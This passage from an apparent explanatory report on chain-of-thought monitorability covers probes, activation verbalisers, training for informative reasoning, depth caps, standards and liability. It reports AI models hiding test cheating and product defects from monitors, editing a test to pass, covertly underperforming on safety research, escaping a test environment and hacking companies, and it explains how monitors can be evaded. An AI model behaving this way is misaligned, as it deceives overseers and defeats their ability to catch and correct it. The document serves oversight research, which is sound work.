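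Confessions come after the fact, so they reveal misconduct but don't prevent it. They also depend on the model recognising what it did. Taylor and colleagues note that problems a model isn't aware of, such as an isolated backdoor, are usually much harder to catch. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that honesty training could become central to oversight as models need their CoTs less. Others doubted that it would carry over from training to real use, because a model might learn to be honest only when it expects to be graded.

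### Scarce labels and shifting representations

A more basic problem for probes is a shortage of training examples. Nobody has thousands of confirmed cases of a leading model plotting sabotage, so researchers train probes on substitutes, such as instructed lies and planted hints, and hope that real plotting produces similar activations. The collapse in probe performance from moral dilemmas to sarcasm suggests that it may not.

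Even harmless labels can take many model runs to produce. For one of their tasks, predicting how confident a model will say it is, Ivanova and colleagues ran 100 exchanges for each question to find the model's normal level. They then picked five unusual CoTs and ran each 15 more times, for a total of 175 exchanges per question. The 175 questions yielded 286 training examples, so each example took about 107 exchanges.

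A model's activations change whenever a developer trains it further. In the secret-word test, the verbaliser still worked on altered copies of the model, which is encouraging, but the alterations were small. Training a new verbaliser for every copy would cost more than the audit. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) offers a possible remedy, a single 4-billion-parameter decoder that explains activations from several models.

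A change in how models represent things would be harder to fix. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists interpretable internal representations among the properties of current systems that may not last. Experts interviewed for the paper disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much that would matter. An English description of such a concept would be approximate at best. Recurrent depth is a smaller problem. It makes the same layer produce several sets of activations for each token, and a probe trained on the first set may not work on the last.

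Developers could also spoil these methods the same way they can spoil the CoT. If they reward a model for activations that a probe or a verbaliser classifies as harmless, training may produce activations that pass this check without changing the model's behaviour.

### Whether the methods are improving fast enough

Pachocki sees great value in combining the two approaches by training monitors on a large scale and giving them direct access to the network's internals. He gives the example of confessions, where a model can draw on the activations behind its earlier answer, which an outside reader of the text can't do. OpenAI is working on such combinations.

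There is some evidence for combining methods. The nine-task benchmark includes an ensemble of probes, word counts, language-model monitors and an AI agent with interpretability tools, with selection done on familiar data and scoring on unfamiliar data. It beat human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the two were compared. Text and activations also have partly different weaknesses. A hint can sway an answer in a single pass without ever appearing in the CoT. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, probes at the end of the CoT detected this better than the text monitor. A long plan is more likely to appear in the text, and none of these experiments shows a probe or a verbaliser following one.

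The tools have developed quickly. Activation oracles appeared in December 2025 and natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and by November other researchers had tested both, improved them and found some of their faults. In most of those tests, researchers used small open-weight models and looked for one thing at a time, such as a secret word or a native language. The no-CoT time horizon also grew quickly over the same year, above all with GPT-6 Astra. To show that internal methods are keeping pace, researchers would need a comparable measure of how long a stretch of unwritten reasoning they can follow, which these studies don't include. For now, a developer can reasonably use a probe to catch a known kind of misbehaviour that the CoT leaves out, but not to argue that a model has no unwritten plan.

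## What would narrow or widen the gap

Probes and verbalisers can't yet replace the chain of thought (CoT), so whether checking keeps up with problem-solving depends for now on how developers design, train and release their models. Researchers have tested some of the options on real models, while others are only promises or proposals. Most would put a company at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't adopt them.

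### Smaller models that reason for longer

A large model that writes little and a smaller one that writes a lot can often solve the same problems. The large model does more computing per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, while the smaller one has to reason more in text that a monitor can read. The disadvantage of choosing the smaller model is called the monitorability tax.

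Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that replacing a large model with a small one that reasons for longer slightly reduces capability and takes more computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one, and so needs about ten times the computing per token. If the large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and the small one needs 20,000, the small one uses twice as much computing. Even if the small model writes three times as fast, the user waits almost seven times as long, and OpenAI's comparison did not include waiting time.

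The medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern, perhaps because OpenAI trained each model only once. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so smaller models might lag further behind on unfamiliar work. A more basic limit is that no smaller model matches the strongest one at full effort, so a company that wants the best possible results can't get them by running a smaller model with more computing.

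Follow-up questions involve the same trade-off but take less compute, because the developer asks them only after an answer looks suspicious. If a follow-up takes as much compute as the original answer and 2% of answers need one, total compute rises by 2%.

### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues had proved that a CoT can help a monitor detect a property of the output only if it carries information about that output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, some of the same researchers turn this information into a reward. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with a CoT z and an output o. Attempt i earns:

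rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own CoT than after the CoTs from the other attempts.

Suppose the online shop's agent makes four attempts at the discount bug. In the first, it writes that it will change the number in the test, and then does so. The edit was 80% likely after that CoT, and 10%, 10% and 20% likely after the other three. The average is 30%, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four CoTs had been equally vague, the edit would have been equally likely after each, and the reward would have been zero.

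The researchers capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the CoTs so that training would concentrate on the rest. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT, to stop it from raising its score with a private code, such as writing "tidy up the module" whenever it was about to edit a test. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade.

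They tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had been damaged by earlier training. In the mildest case, they had trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to write less, which lowered its score for coverage and legibility on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

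The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained against a monitor while it wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A second copy of GPT-OSS-120B was trained on synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers, then shown text about a monitor that checked for such concealment.

| Model and measure | Before the new training | After it |
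|---|---|---|
| Qwen: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen: cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen: false alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-OSS: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Out of every 100 Qwen programs, about 85 were undetected cheats before the training and about 17 afterwards. Most of that improvement came from better behaviour, with the share of correct programs rising from 11% to 49%. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats. Simply rewarding Qwen for longer chains of thought produced text of about the same length, but the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the cheats.

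The training method also made an undamaged model easier to check. On three collections of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the model's chain of thought got 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. A probe on the model's activations improved by 3 to 9 points, so the same training could support both kinds of checking.

This is the most promising technical result so far, but it was tested only on models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and none ran as an agent over many steps. Scoring every output against every CoT would take a lot of compute in that setting. The researchers don't know whether the gains survive further training or a model that actively tries to evade its monitor. The reward also covers only information about the output, so in the thyroid experiment, a CoT that clearly led to the diagnosis could earn the full reward without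 mentioning that the patient's sex had influenced it.

### A cap on recurrent depth

Developers could agree to cap the number of steps between one readable token and the next. With a cap of 200 steps, a 100-layer model could run all its layers twice but not three times. The cap would have to apply during use as well as training, because developers can raise the number of loops in some looped models after training.

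Such a cap would necessarily stop a model from carrying out 1,000 dependent steps without writing them down. But it wouldn't limit how well the model uses the steps it has, and OpenAI's November study links no-CoT capability to lower perplexity as well as to architecture. A cap at Astra's level would therefore prevent a much worse loss later, but probably wouldn't reverse the one that has already happened.

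The Frontier Model Forum asks companies to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long sequences of steps until interpretability offers similar insight. A developer that did this would give up whatever efficiency further looping offers. The request applies only "all else equal", so a company could still decide that the efficiency is worth more.

### Keeping rewards away from the CoT

Penalising a model for what it writes in its CoT can teach it to stop writing about its cheating, so the same brief recommends that developers not train CoTs to "look nice". A company that follows this advice gives up a quick way to reduce misbehaviour and has to tolerate some unpleasant text. It also has to check that its graders can't see the CoTs, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both exposed CoTs to graders by accident. Even when graders see only the output, training on their grades can change the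 reasoning.

The results on informative reasoning complicate the rule, because that training does reward the CoT. The important factor seems to be whether a reward favours hiding something. However, an auditor can easily check whether any grader received the CoT, while judging whether a reward is harmless takes expertise and may require retraining a model. A strict ban with a few named exceptions would probably be easier to enforce than a general principle. The Forum leaves room for one such exception, saying that process supervision, in which a grader scores the individual steps, might be worth some loss of monitorability.

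### Publishing the figures

If developers published no-CoT horizons and controllability scores for every model, outsiders could anticipate a decline in monitorability and compare companies. OpenAI has promised to report monitorability results, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also asks developers to give third parties access to CoTs.

The tests use little computing compared with training, but publishing the results does not by itself make models easier to check. OpenAI published Astra's decline on the day it released the model. Companies could also train their models to improve a published score. For example, a company could train its model to disobey instructions about capital letters in its CoT, which would lower the controllability score without affecting the model's ability to leave a fact out.

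Outsiders also need people inside the company who can explain the figures. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Korbak had worked on the cause of Astra's decline and had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They warn that colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts could get them fired. This is their side of the dispute, but if they are right, less information about monitorability will get out, whatever the company has formally committed to.

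### Limits and shared standards

When OpenAI released Astra, it also said it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, The Stack reported. It didn't name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra is to it, and any future decline could fall within it. The exception is reasonable in principle, since better evidence of alignment would make monitoring less important, but OpenAI would judge that evidence itself.

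In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports across countries. A week later, near the end of the month, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases of the kind used in aviation remain an aspiration.

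On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the most specific proposal, which would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each of a series of thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the first check would concern monitorability, and perplexity would be one measure of whether a model had reached a threshold. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the first check.

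Perplexity is a sensible trigger in that it is easy to measure and a lower value tends to go with more unwritten reasoning. But figures from two companies aren't directly comparable, because their software may split the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models give a paragraph the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 40. The model that splits the paragraph into 20 tokens has a perplexity of exp(40/20), or about 7.4, while the one that splits it into 25 has a perplexity of exp(40/25), or about 5.0. A standard would have to use the same text for every model and measure the result per character.

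A threshold based on perplexity after pretraining would also miss any increase in controllability from later training, so a model could become harder to monitor without setting off the trigger. The trigger would need to include no-CoT and controllability tests on the finished model.

### Reporting duties and the law

Korbak and colleagues called for monitorability reports in 2025, and Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies file them with the AI Office. The code is voluntary, and the filings need not be shared with competitors or independent researchers. Their main value is that someone outside the company would have the figures before an accident, though this is weaker than requiring models to reach a minimum score.

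The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs so that people can monitor the risks those systems cause. The Stack suggests that Astra's decline could be an obstacle for European organisations that want to use it. The pressure this creates depends on what the logs must contain. A complete record of an agent's commands may satisfy the rule even if the accompanying CoT is empty.

In the United States, O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They start from the incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department and another in which a Google model broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

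Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended, and when an AI agent causes harm, its CoT is one of the few records that offer evidence of this. A developer whose model leaves no such record might therefore find it easier to call an attack an honest mistake. A law could reverse that advantage, for example by holding developers strictly liable for harm caused by agents whose reasoning investigators can't reconstruct. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep CoTs informative. Courts would need a way to decide what counts as an adequate record, and even a readable CoT can mislead investigators, as Mythos 5's invalid excuses in UK AISI's test show.

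### The incentive to defect

A company that accepts a limit alone can lose ground to competitors that don't, which is OpenAI's argument for a shared standard. Suppose two developers can each adopt a design that makes their models better but harder to monitor. Adopting it earns a developer 3 units. Each adoption also costs both developers 2 units, because an accident could bring restrictions on the whole industry. With these invented numbers, the first developer's result is:

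| First developer | Second developer refrains | Second developer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 0 | −2 |
| Adopts | 1 | −1 |

The first developer is better off by 1 unit if it adopts the design, whatever the second does. The same is true of the second, so both adopt it and end up at −1 when they could have had 0. A binding rule would leave both better off if each could check that the other was obeying it.

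The counterargument is that an agent nobody can monitor is also less useful. If customers don't trust it with valuable work, or the developer can't work out why it fails, the company that adopts the design bears the loss. In the example, a private loss of more than 1 unit would remove its incentive to adopt the design. There are signs that companies value monitoring. OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers, despite what it calls a significant computing cost. OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon.

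This argument works better against large losses of monitorability than against small ones. Customers can see what an agent does but can't read OpenAI's raw CoTs, so they would notice a slightly less informative CoT only if the agent's work got worse. The failures that CoTs are most useful for catching, such as deliberate underperformance, may not affect sales for a long time. OpenAI released Astra with lower monitorability, so a moderate loss evidently doesn't make a model unsellable. A company probably wouldn't adopt a design that made its agents unmanageable all at once, but it could reach that point through many small changes.

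### Slowing down

Slower development gives researchers more time to improve checks before the next model arrives. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, tied the company's pace to stronger safeguards, including wider chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI had just dealt with the Hugging Face incident and had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks. It has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this hurt its competitive position. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition supporting such measures.

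Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but believes broader measures are also needed. One reason is that a delay by a single company may not postpone much.

If the no-CoT horizon doubled every eight months, as in the invented example, it would grow by about 29% in 90 days. A pause that delayed every developer's progress by 90 days would postpone all of that growth. If only one company paused its largest training run, its competitors would continue, and its own smaller experiments could let it start the later run with better methods. The company's security and alignment teams would still have 90 more days to prepare for the next model, which could help a good deal if they used the time well.

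Delay has its own risks. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, for example by securing computer networks before attackers get equally good models. Pachocki still doubts that any company can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until shared safety standards exist. Government agencies, international bodies or a network of outside auditors could enforce those standards.

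### AI systems that do alignment research

Automation that speeds up AI development could also speed up work on checking it. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Pachocki wants this increasingly automated research to focus on new methods for alignment and monitoring, and to build safety cases for more capable models step by step.

Some problems with chains of thought would suit an automated researcher, because software can measure progress on them. An agent could try hundreds of variations on the reward for informative reasoning and keep those that raised a monitor's recall without adding false alarms. But it might also raise the score without making real misbehaviour easier to catch, so people would need to test the results on cases the agent had never seen.

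Speeding up research on checking narrows the gap only if capability research speeds up less. If automation made both five times faster, their relative pace would stay the same and people would have a fifth of the time to react to each new model. Pachocki points out that the main advances in alignment and monitoring have come from general AI progress, so it may be hard to speed up one without the other. Capability research also has more goals that software can score, while models still perform close to chance when choosing between safety proposals.

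Trust is also a problem, because Astra has covertly underperformed on some safety research. A developer that uses such a model to improve its monitors already needs good monitors, or at least people with enough time to check the most important results themselves.

The table lists the conditions, with the strength of the evidence for the direction given.

| Condition | Effect on the gap | Evidence |
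|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | Narrows it, except at the highest capability | Moderate: one family of models, each trained once |
| Training for informative reasoning | Narrows it | Moderate: three repaired models, none at the frontier |
| Better pretraining | Widens it | Moderate: tests of no-CoT capability, an imperfect proxy |
| Cap on recurrent depth | Stops one way of widening it | Strong on long unwritten chains, weak on Astra's decline |
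| No rewards for harmless-looking CoTs | Stops one way of widening it | Strong for direct pressure from a monitor, weaker for accidental grading |
| Published figures and EU filings | Narrow it only if someone acts on them | Weak |
| OpenAI's unnamed limit | Unclear | None yet |
| Shared standard with a stated threshold | Narrows it if enforced | Untested |
| Legal liability for unreadable agents | Might narrow it | Untested |
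| Competition between developers | Probably widens it | Weak: mainly argument, plus Astra's release |
| A delay by one company | Probably narrows it slightly | Untested |
| Automated alignment research | Could do either | Weak: mainly argument |
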